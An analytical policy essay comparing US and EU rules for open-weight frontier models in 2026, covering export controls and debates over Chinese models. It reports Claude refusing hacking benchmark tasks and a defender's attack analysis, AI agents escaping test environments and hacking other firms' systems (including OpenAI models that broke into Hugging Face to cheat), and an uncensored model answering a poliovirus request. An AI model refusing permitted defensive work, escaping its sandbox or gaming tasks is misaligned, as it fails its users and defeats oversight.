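The US and the EU treat highly capable open-weight models very differently. In the summer of 2026, the US government set up a voluntary review of new frontier models and reportedly left open-weight models out of it. The EU's AI Act exempts most open models from some paperwork, but the most capable ones have the same duties as hosted models. The EU's approach is better in principle, because testing an open-weight model before release is useful even if anyone can later remove its safeguards. In practice, neither system gives a government much power over a Chinese developer that won't cooperate.

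### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for reviewing the models that score highest on the test.

The test for a "covered frontier model" is advanced cyber capability. Officials set the threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model has reached it. The order mentions no other kind of danger, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

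A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access so they can protect important infrastructure. The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government has a say in who joins. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for the review, but industry representatives objected that this would delay releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

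The scheme is voluntary for developers, and the order bars using it as the basis for mandatory licences. It doesn't distinguish between open-weight and hosted models. Another part of the order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whichever kind of model they use.

Critics doubt that the review is voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Fable offline. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the controls were an implicit threat to every other developer. It points to OpenAI, which two weeks later limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released the model widely only after officials agreed. Such pressure works best on American companies with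 hosted models, because the government can threaten to interrupt their service.

### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, White House staff showed the finished framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not publish it. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from people who were briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". The definition excludes open models, a restriction that does not appear in the order.

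During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. This clause matters less than the exclusion, because nobody can recall published weights, while a review before publication could still change a developer's plans.

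*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exclusion as covering open models made by US companies, while other accounts mention open models in general. The difference has little practical effect, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to volunteer its unreleased models to the NSA.

The exclusion may not be permanent. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unresolved. The government had announced no extension by early November.

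The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October, the White House cyber office replied that all 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

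Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have also asked for the framework to be published. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. That seems right, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test, whereas an attacker would gain nothing from learning whether the framework covers open weights. Smaller developers have more to lose from the secrecy. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview, so mostly large companies with hosted models know the rules.

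### The case for reviewing open models too

Nine days after the August meeting, Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made the case for ending the exclusion in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). He argues that publishing weights is a business choice that does nothing to make a model safer, so any reason the government has for reviewing a closed model also applies to an open one.

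MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, the hosted version 1.1 reached the internet because the testing company had misconfigured the environment, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. Under the reported framework, that plan would exempt version 1.2 from the review, even though it could behave the same way. MacCarthy also cites Kimi K3, which escaped its own test environment but didn't break into anyone else's systems.

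Both examples are accidents, but the argument is at least as strong for misuse. Someone who wanted to use version 1.2 to attack a company would have all of the model's abilities and could also retrain it privately.

The definition is also unclear about open-weight models that start out as hosted ones, as many do, and MacCarthy does not discuss this problem. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own servers before publishing the weights, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3. If "closed-source" refers to a model's status at launch, the framework would cover such models. If it refers to the developer's plans, a company could avoid the review by promising to publish the weights later.

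MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia, which sells AI chips and publishes open-weight models, and the newly formed Little Tech Association. The campaign opposed restrictions that some officials had suggested placing on Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but doesn't think rejecting a ban is a reason to exempt them from safety reviews. Another possible reason for the exclusion, according to Tech Brew, is that the administration wants American companies to publish more open models.

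In the longer run, MacCarthy wants Congress to make reviews mandatory for both open and closed models. He also thinks the US is giving up leverage by letting Chinese developers of open models into its market without requiring them to meet American safety rules. If every model had to meet those rules before its developer could sell or offer it in the US, Chinese companies and officials would have a reason to negotiate over shared standards.

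### Testing a model whose safeguards anyone can remove

The usual reply is that reviewing open models is pointless, because a government might approve a model that refuses dangerous requests and a criminal would then use a copy that no longer refuses anything. MacCarthy himself gives the example of Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who told an uncensored Chinese model that he wanted to start a global pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus in a laboratory. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not say whether the answer was accurate.

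He responds that people can also remove closed models' safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. This is only partly true, because a distilled copy has only some of the original's ability. A hosted model's provider can also refuse to allow fine-tuning, or notice and stop either attempt, but nobody can do this with a private copy of an open-weight model.

The reply therefore has real force against tests of safeguards, which mainly show what people who use the model as released will encounter.

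Capability tests measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. That is the right thing to measure for an open-weight model if anyone can stop it from refusing. These tests are easy to confuse with tests of safeguards because refusals can interfere with measuring ability. When the safety organisation SaferAI tested several models on hacking tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark, The Next Web reports. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, so the test measured its hacking ability, but for Opus it mostly measured the safeguards. A government that works with the developer can avoid this problem by testing a version without safeguards.

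The executive order's classified benchmark tests capability, so the objection that safeguards can be removed from open-weight models is a poor reason to exempt those models from it.

After a worrying result, a hosted model's provider can strengthen its classifiers or restrict access and still release the model. An open-weight developer has fewer options, such as delaying publication, removing the dangerous ability from the weights where possible, or keeping the model on its own servers. Even if the developer published the weights, trusted partners could use the review period to look for flaws in their software before criminals had the model. Thirty days would not be long, though, given how slowly maintainers fixed the open-source flaws that Project Glasswing reported.

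A test can also miss capabilities that an attacker might add later with the kind of post-training that improved GLM-5.3. Reviewers of an open-weight model should therefore test a version deliberately trained for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This takes more time and expertise than testing the released version, so it would be hard to fit into a 30-day window unless the developer had already done most of the work.

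### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, place duties on the provider, usually the company that developed the model. Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from some of these duties if the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify, so some open-weight models fall outside the exemption.

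The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning its capabilities are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU.

| Duty | Hosted model without systemic risk | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
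| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The exemption covers duties that publishing a model already partly fulfils. Anyone can examine a published model, so the developer has less need to send documents to each company that uses it. The duties on copyright and training data remain because people can't tell from the weights what the developer trained the model on.

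Openness does nothing comparable to reduce systemic risk. Under the Act's preamble, an open-source licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk from the rules. Because it may be harder to make a model comply after an open release, the preamble stresses the value of telling regulators early.

### The compute presumption

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite meeting the threshold.

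Some capable open models have stayed below the threshold. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters that a model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2, its leading model of 2025, used 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is only about 30 percent of the threshold, although Kimi K2 was one of the best open models of its time.

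The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can consider factors such as benchmark results, the number of users and the model's size. This makes the EU's test more flexible than a pure compute limit, but the developer may have published the weights before the Commission acts.

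Developers can show that they meet the systemic-risk duties by following a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drew up in 2025. The code covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation. Under it, developers should test models with techniques that match what people intent on misuse could realistically do. For an open-weight model, this should include removing its refusals, which largely answers the objection that reviewers would be testing the wrong version.

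The code also applies a version of marginal risk. Its commitment to protect models from theft doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. A thief would gain little from stealing it. But as open models improve, the exemption covers increasingly capable hosted models, regardless of how much absolute harm they could do.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

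Many people and companies may modify an open-weight model after its publication. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the cut-off would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

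Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than the cut-off. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their small filtered models for about 17 hours on two high-end chips. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, that comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 1/27,000 of the cut-off. Retraining a much larger model would take more, but someone who published an uncensored version would almost certainly still stay below the cut-off.

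The high cut-off protects the many small companies that adapt open models for harmless purposes and could not afford a systemic-risk assessment. But it is based on computing power, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly stay with the original developer, though other laws, such as the UK's offences for image-abuse tools, can apply to people who adapt a model for crime.

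A developer can try to avoid those duties by clearly excluding the EU in its licence. The guidelines then treat a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU as the model's provider. A European start-up could become responsible for assessing a model it didn't train and whose training data it has never seen, so most start-ups would probably choose another model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

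The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, and order a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

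Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These cases concern accidents at companies that host their best models, so they will be a limited guide to how the Commission would treat an open-weight developer.

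### California and New York

The two main US state laws use the same criteria to cover developers of open and closed models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 requires these developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Letting others copy or modify a model counts as releasing it, so the law covers published weights. Openness does matter for one duty, because developers have to describe how they protect a model's weights from theft only if those weights are unreleased.

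### Kimi K3.1 Pro in the United States and the EU

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a test case for how these rules would apply to a highly capable Chinese open-weight model. It roughly matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated network attacks.

In the US, the NSA could probably decide that Kimi K3.1 Pro meets the order's threshold for hacking ability, since the order refers to AI models in general. But the reported framework would exclude it because it is an open model, and Moonshot would have to volunteer for the review anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework was never going to be the right tool for models such as Kimi K3. American companies could therefore start using Kimi K3.1 Pro without any federal safety review.

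The government can still test such a model outside the framework. CAISI did so with Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot planned to publish its weights. The results gave defenders advance warning, but CAISI had no authority to delay the release. The government would have to rely on other powers, such as trade restrictions, to keep American companies from using Chinese models.

An American company with a hosted model of similar ability would face pressure to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that this difference in treatment could help Chinese open-source companies. American open-weight developers are exempt too, so they could also benefit, but Chinese companies make many of the best open models.

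The EU's rules would apply to Moonshot even though it is based in Beijing, because under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public download site can count as placing it on the EU market. Kimi K3 would cross the 10²⁵ threshold if Moonshot trained it with more than about 3.4 times the compute it used for Kimi K2. That is plausible because K3 has nearly three times as many parameters, although the total number of parameters does not determine training compute. Even if K3 fell below the threshold, the Commission could use UK AISI's results as evidence for designating it.

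Moonshot would then have to test the model for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and appoint a representative in the EU. If it refused, the Commission could fine it and order it to withdraw the model. Collecting the fine could be difficult if Moonshot had few assets in Europe, and the order would not remove existing copies. European banks and software companies would probably stop using the model to avoid legal trouble, but criminals would have no reason to stop.

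If someone then published an uncensored version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, they would have used far too little computing power to become its provider under the AI Act, and the US framework would not apply. The best chance to prevent the harm would have been before Moonshot published the weights, when it could still test what an uncensored version could do and keep the model on its own servers.

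## The 2026 dispute over restricting Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, during a debate in Washington over whether American companies should be free to use Chinese models. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Anthropic did not sign, but said it also opposed a ban. By December, the US government had not imposed a ban, but it had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and had tightened controls on chips. Neither measure does much to stop criminal misuse. Duties on the companies that host open models would probably reduce misuse more than a ban would, though they would not apply to anyone with a private copy.

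### From launch to published weights in 11 days

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July. The model came close to the best American ones on general tests and cost much less to use. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some officials were again pushing for restrictions. In 2025 the administration had considered four:

- putting Chinese AI developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist
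- letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using supply-chain rules against Chinese open models
- issuing an official warning about Chinese developers, which would discourage American companies from using their models

Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all four. Some of those officials had since left the government, and Kimi K3 gave their opponents a new argument.

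Over the next few days, senior officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, defended open models and the ordinary distillation that developers use to make smaller, cheaper ones, but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" meant to steal American technology. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), this distinction could let the government act against Chinese companies without restricting open models in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

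The industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 27 July, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. After that, American restrictions could affect only who ran the model and on whose servers.

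### What the government had done by December

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation, despite the threat to do so. On 24 November, Commerce added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore and six companies linked to Megaspeed to its export blacklist, but ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) attributes this to fears that they would divert AI chips to China.

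Diplomacy may explain some of the restraint. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* relays a Reuters report that a government committee had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies. The administration held off because it feared worsening tensions with China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, offered another explanation, telling Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed-model oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

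A listing might also have achieved less than its supporters hoped. The list mainly restricts what companies may send to a listed firm, although Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access. Hugging Face ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model in July, when Z.ai was already on the list under the name Zhipu.

The government went further with its own computers. In December 2025, the annual defence act gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models (Sharma, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security then ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order is dated 24 July, the same day as the industry letter, but the government did not publish it until October. It also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, but exempts national security systems and lets agencies request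 exceptions (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems*, 2026).

Congress considered wider limits. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from using any AI model from a "foreign entity of concern". The Senate's version of the next defence act would require the Pentagon to ban models from at least ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, and models derived from them. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described another bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

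On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into how Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor used Chinese models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a "bill of materials" naming the AI models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

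### Do defenders need open models?

Amodei accepts most of the industry letter's economic arguments for open weights but disagrees with it more on security. The letter argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to attacks.

Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 in July, after Claude refused to analyse an attack, is good evidence for this. The attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face's systems to cheat. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 worked through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

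A vetted access programme might have met the same need if Hugging Face had joined one before the attack. The case also cannot show that giving a model to everybody helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and his main example is biology. He argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, he says, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid vaccines.

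Biology seems to favour the attacker more than software does. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a vaccine has to be designed, trialled, manufactured and distributed. But the public evidence that open models can guide someone through making a biological weapon is still limited. Amodei's example is therefore a good reason to test models before release, but weaker evidence that Kimi K3 itself is dangerous.

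Amodei wants those tests to settle which side gains more. They can measure a model's capabilities but not how quickly hospitals and software makers can respond, which also affects the balance.

### Does outside inspection make models safer?

The letter compares open weights with open-source software, which many people can examine and improve. According to the letter, outside researchers will find weaknesses in open models and develop safeguards for them. Amodei rejects the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

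The comparison with software is only partly helpful. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source code can identify the faulty lines, and others can check the correction, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Software users also usually want the corrected version, while a criminal will prefer the model without the new safeguard.

Open weights make research easier because researchers can test a model without the developer's permission, and others can repeat the test on the same version years later. Such testing is more useful for finding a model's dangers than for protecting people from copies already in use.

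### Are a few closed models a single point of failure?

According to the letter, closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". If the economy relies on a few of them, one failure can affect many people. Amodei does not answer this argument directly, though he agrees that open weights give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

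The argument is strong on reliability. In June, one government order led Anthropic to cut off every Fable customer in the world, while a company with its own copy of an open model would have kept working. But concentration helps against misuse, because a provider can fix a flaw for all its users at once.

Many companies may build products on the same open base model, and the House committees warn that each product can inherit the model's behaviour with no disclosure of its source. A hidden fault in a popular base model could then affect products from companies that do not know they share it.

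The letter also asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This approach suits hosted models better than open ones because, as the letter acknowledges, modified versions of a published model are hard to trace or reverse.

Neither the letter nor Amodei supports banning open weights. The main policy difference is that Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, while the letter does not call for it.

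### Commercial interests

Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to run their own models, so it benefits when open models spread. It has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer that signed the letter. Start-ups, which save money by using cheap open models, also signed. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that excellent open-source models "should be used".

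Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells access to hosted models, acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but says that this has never been his goal. David Sacks accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. A source told Axios that every three to five months, such labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. The source did not name the labs, and Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban.

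The measures Amodei does support also suit his company. Action against distillation would protect Anthropic's product, and limits on chip sales to China would deprive Nvidia of customers. But business interests don't fully predict where companies stood, since Google and OpenAI also sell closed models and still signed the letter. They may have found it easy to sign because it didn't require them to do anything.

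Moonshot has commercial reasons for publishing weights. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company, and Sharma cites reports that Moonshot's income from paid API access tripled after the release.

### Control points after publication

Governments can still act against companies that distribute, host or use a published model. Acting against each type of company affects a different group of users.

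| Control point | Users it reaches | Users it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download sites | People who look for a model on a well-known site | Anyone who already has a copy, or who finds one on a foreign site or file-sharing network |
| Cloud companies and inference providers | Customers who can't run a large model themselves | Groups with their own hardware, and customers of foreign hosts |
| Government purchasing | Agencies and the companies that sell to them | Other companies, private individuals and criminals |
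| Company liability | Businesses with money and a reputation to lose | Anonymous users, and foreign companies with no American assets |

Hugging Face is an American company and would probably obey an order to remove a model. Finding altered copies would be harder. A site can automatically recognise an exact duplicate of a file, but further training changes the model's weights, and whoever uploads the result can rename it.

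Controls are more useful when they target the companies that host models, especially the largest models. Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, so most users must pay a host to run it. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) also argues that policymakers should focus on the firms that provide access to models.

The order that officials considered in 2025 might have protected a host's customers from a flaw hidden in a Chinese model, but it would not have protected the public from customers who misuse the model. Someone could use a hosted copy of Kimi K3 to attack a hospital without breaching the host's own security. A rule aimed at misuse would require monitoring and identity checks for risky work, and there is no reason to limit it to Chinese models.

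Liability could support such a rule. A host that had to pay damages for ignoring clear signs of an attack would have a reason to look for them. But a host that had to pay for every crime its customers committed might stop offering open models, and lawful customers would lose access too.

Government purchasing rules affect almost nobody who wants to commit a crime. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the DeepSeek order does not apply to private businesses or individuals. Purchasing rules can still keep government data away from a foreign company or keep an untrusted model out of important systems. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 because it was worried about data collection and leaks.

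### Would a ban reduce misuse?

Amodei objects to banning American companies from using Chinese models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The ban would stop a bank from using the models but not an extortionist with a private copy.

Attacks on South Korean financial companies show how limited an American ban could be. The House committees report that an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks within days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban would have obstructed the attacker only if the operation relied on an American host or download site.

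Supporters of a ban can reply that it would be worthwhile even if it didn't stop every criminal. If American sites and hosts dropped Chinese models, some users would give up and others would spend time and money finding a replacement. The Cambridge study supports this argument with forum members' complaints about private models. A ban might also discourage companies from making the guides, tools and compressed versions that help unskilled people run a model.

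But a blocked user could still easily switch to another service or model. Moonshot sells access to Kimi through its own service, and hosts outside the US could offer the same model. A ban on Chinese models would also leave American open-weight models available, such as gpt-oss and Reflection's Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model released in October. If an attacker moved from an American host to a foreign one, American police might find it harder to get the records.

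Enforcement would also be difficult. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that companies can run open-weight models on private infrastructure. Officials would have to find out which models those machines were running, including renamed copies inside other companies' products. Large businesses would probably comply for fear of penalties, but they are among the users least likely to commit the crimes the ban is meant to prevent.

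A ban would therefore probably reduce misuse somewhat, mainly among beginners who want a model too large to run at home. Rules requiring hosts to monitor their customers would hinder many of the same people, while letting companies such as Hugging Face keep using the models for defence.

### Export controls on weights

American export controls on weights cannot keep Chinese models out, but they could stop American developers from publishing their own. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the export of certain closed weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

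Extending such controls to open models would largely end open publication, because developers would have to check who was downloading the weights. Just Security has argued that this would harm American innovation and do little about misuse at home. It would also leave Chinese models available to the same users. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

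### Chip controls

Advanced chips are the most obvious chokepoint, since a developer needs large numbers of them to train a leading model. Amodei supports strict limits on selling them to China, mainly to stop authoritarian governments from building more powerful AI than the US and using it for military superiority or repression. He expects the limits to help only indirectly against cyberattacks and biological attacks, by slowing the training of models that US law can't reach.

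American limits on chip exports did not stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips over the internet in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also extends licensing for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might divert the chips.

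John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, welcomed the rule as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). His argument is mainly about national competition, but the rule could also help against misuse if it made Chinese developers take longer to match the best hosted models, because defenders would have more time to fix their software. The rule does nothing about Kimi K3.1 Pro or the other models that people have already downloaded.

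### Action against distillation

Distillation takes far less computing power than training a comparable model from scratch, so it can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Amodei argues that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the leading American ones, but can't help them catch up completely.

In October, Anthropic described new defences against customers who collect Claude's answers on an industrial scale. Zhou's account includes three kinds:

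- **Limits on what users can extract:** customers can no longer edit a conversation's history to make the model reveal its reasoning, and older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
- **Detection:** a two-stage system looks for bulk collection, with a false-positive rate that Anthropic puts below 0.1 percent.
- **Higher costs:** Anthropic reduces suspicious customers' quotas, bans accounts and charges for some malicious requests even when it returns no useful answer.

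Anthropic reported that, because of these steps, others could extract 90 to 99 percent less reasoning, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It lost revenue and risked disrupting honest customers. It urged other providers to adopt similar defences, since distillers could otherwise move to a less protected service. Sacks suggested that such defences might reduce the need for government action.

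How much this will slow Chinese developers depends on how much of their progress comes from distillation. Uren reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, and that Nathan Lambert also thought its effect was overstated. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's models.

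Anthropic also presents distillation as a misuse problem. TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military* quotes the company's warning that foreign labs can remove a model's safeguards and pass its abilities to their military and intelligence services. This concern about state misuse is plausible, but ordinary criminals benefit mainly when a developer publishes a model, whether it distilled the model or trained it independently.

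By late November, the chip rule and the defences against distillation had left Chinese developers facing a "dire future", according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. If that proves right, open-weight models could fall further behind hosted ones. But Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights that month, so any effect on misuse would appear only in later models.

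### The First Amendment

A law against publishing or downloading weights could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Sharma doubts that a true download ban would be lawful and notes that the restrictions Congress has passed all work through government purchasing.

It is unclear whether weights count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because no person writes them and nobody can read them the way they would read a program. Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted the program's function, not the ideas it expressed.

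Restricting the weights could still raise a First Amendment problem even though they come from abroad. A Chinese company publishing from Beijing has no First Amendment rights of its own, but Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask in writing for foreign communist propaganda before the post office would deliver it.

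To defend a ban on downloading Chinese model weights, the government could cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision upholding a law that required TikTok to leave Chinese ownership or shut down in the US. The Court relied on the risk that China would collect data about Americans. That reasoning fits DeepSeek's own app better than a downloaded model, which can run without sending anything to its developer. For a ban on weights, the government would probably need evidence of harm the model itself could do.

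*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. Based on past film censorship cases, these protections could include short deadlines for officials, a duty on the government to justify a refusal, and quick review by a judge. A licensing system limited to models with measured dangerous abilities would be easier to defend than one based on the developer's nationality.

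These limits mostly apply to laws about publishing and receiving weights. The government can still choose what software it buys, and Hugging Face can still remove a model under its own rules. Requiring inference providers to check their customers would probably raise fewer problems, because it would regulate a commercial service and leave the weights available to read and study.

### Beijing may limit its own releases

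Unlike Washington, the Chinese government could stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model. In July, reports emerged that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. The House committees mention similar reports about overseas access to China's most advanced systems.

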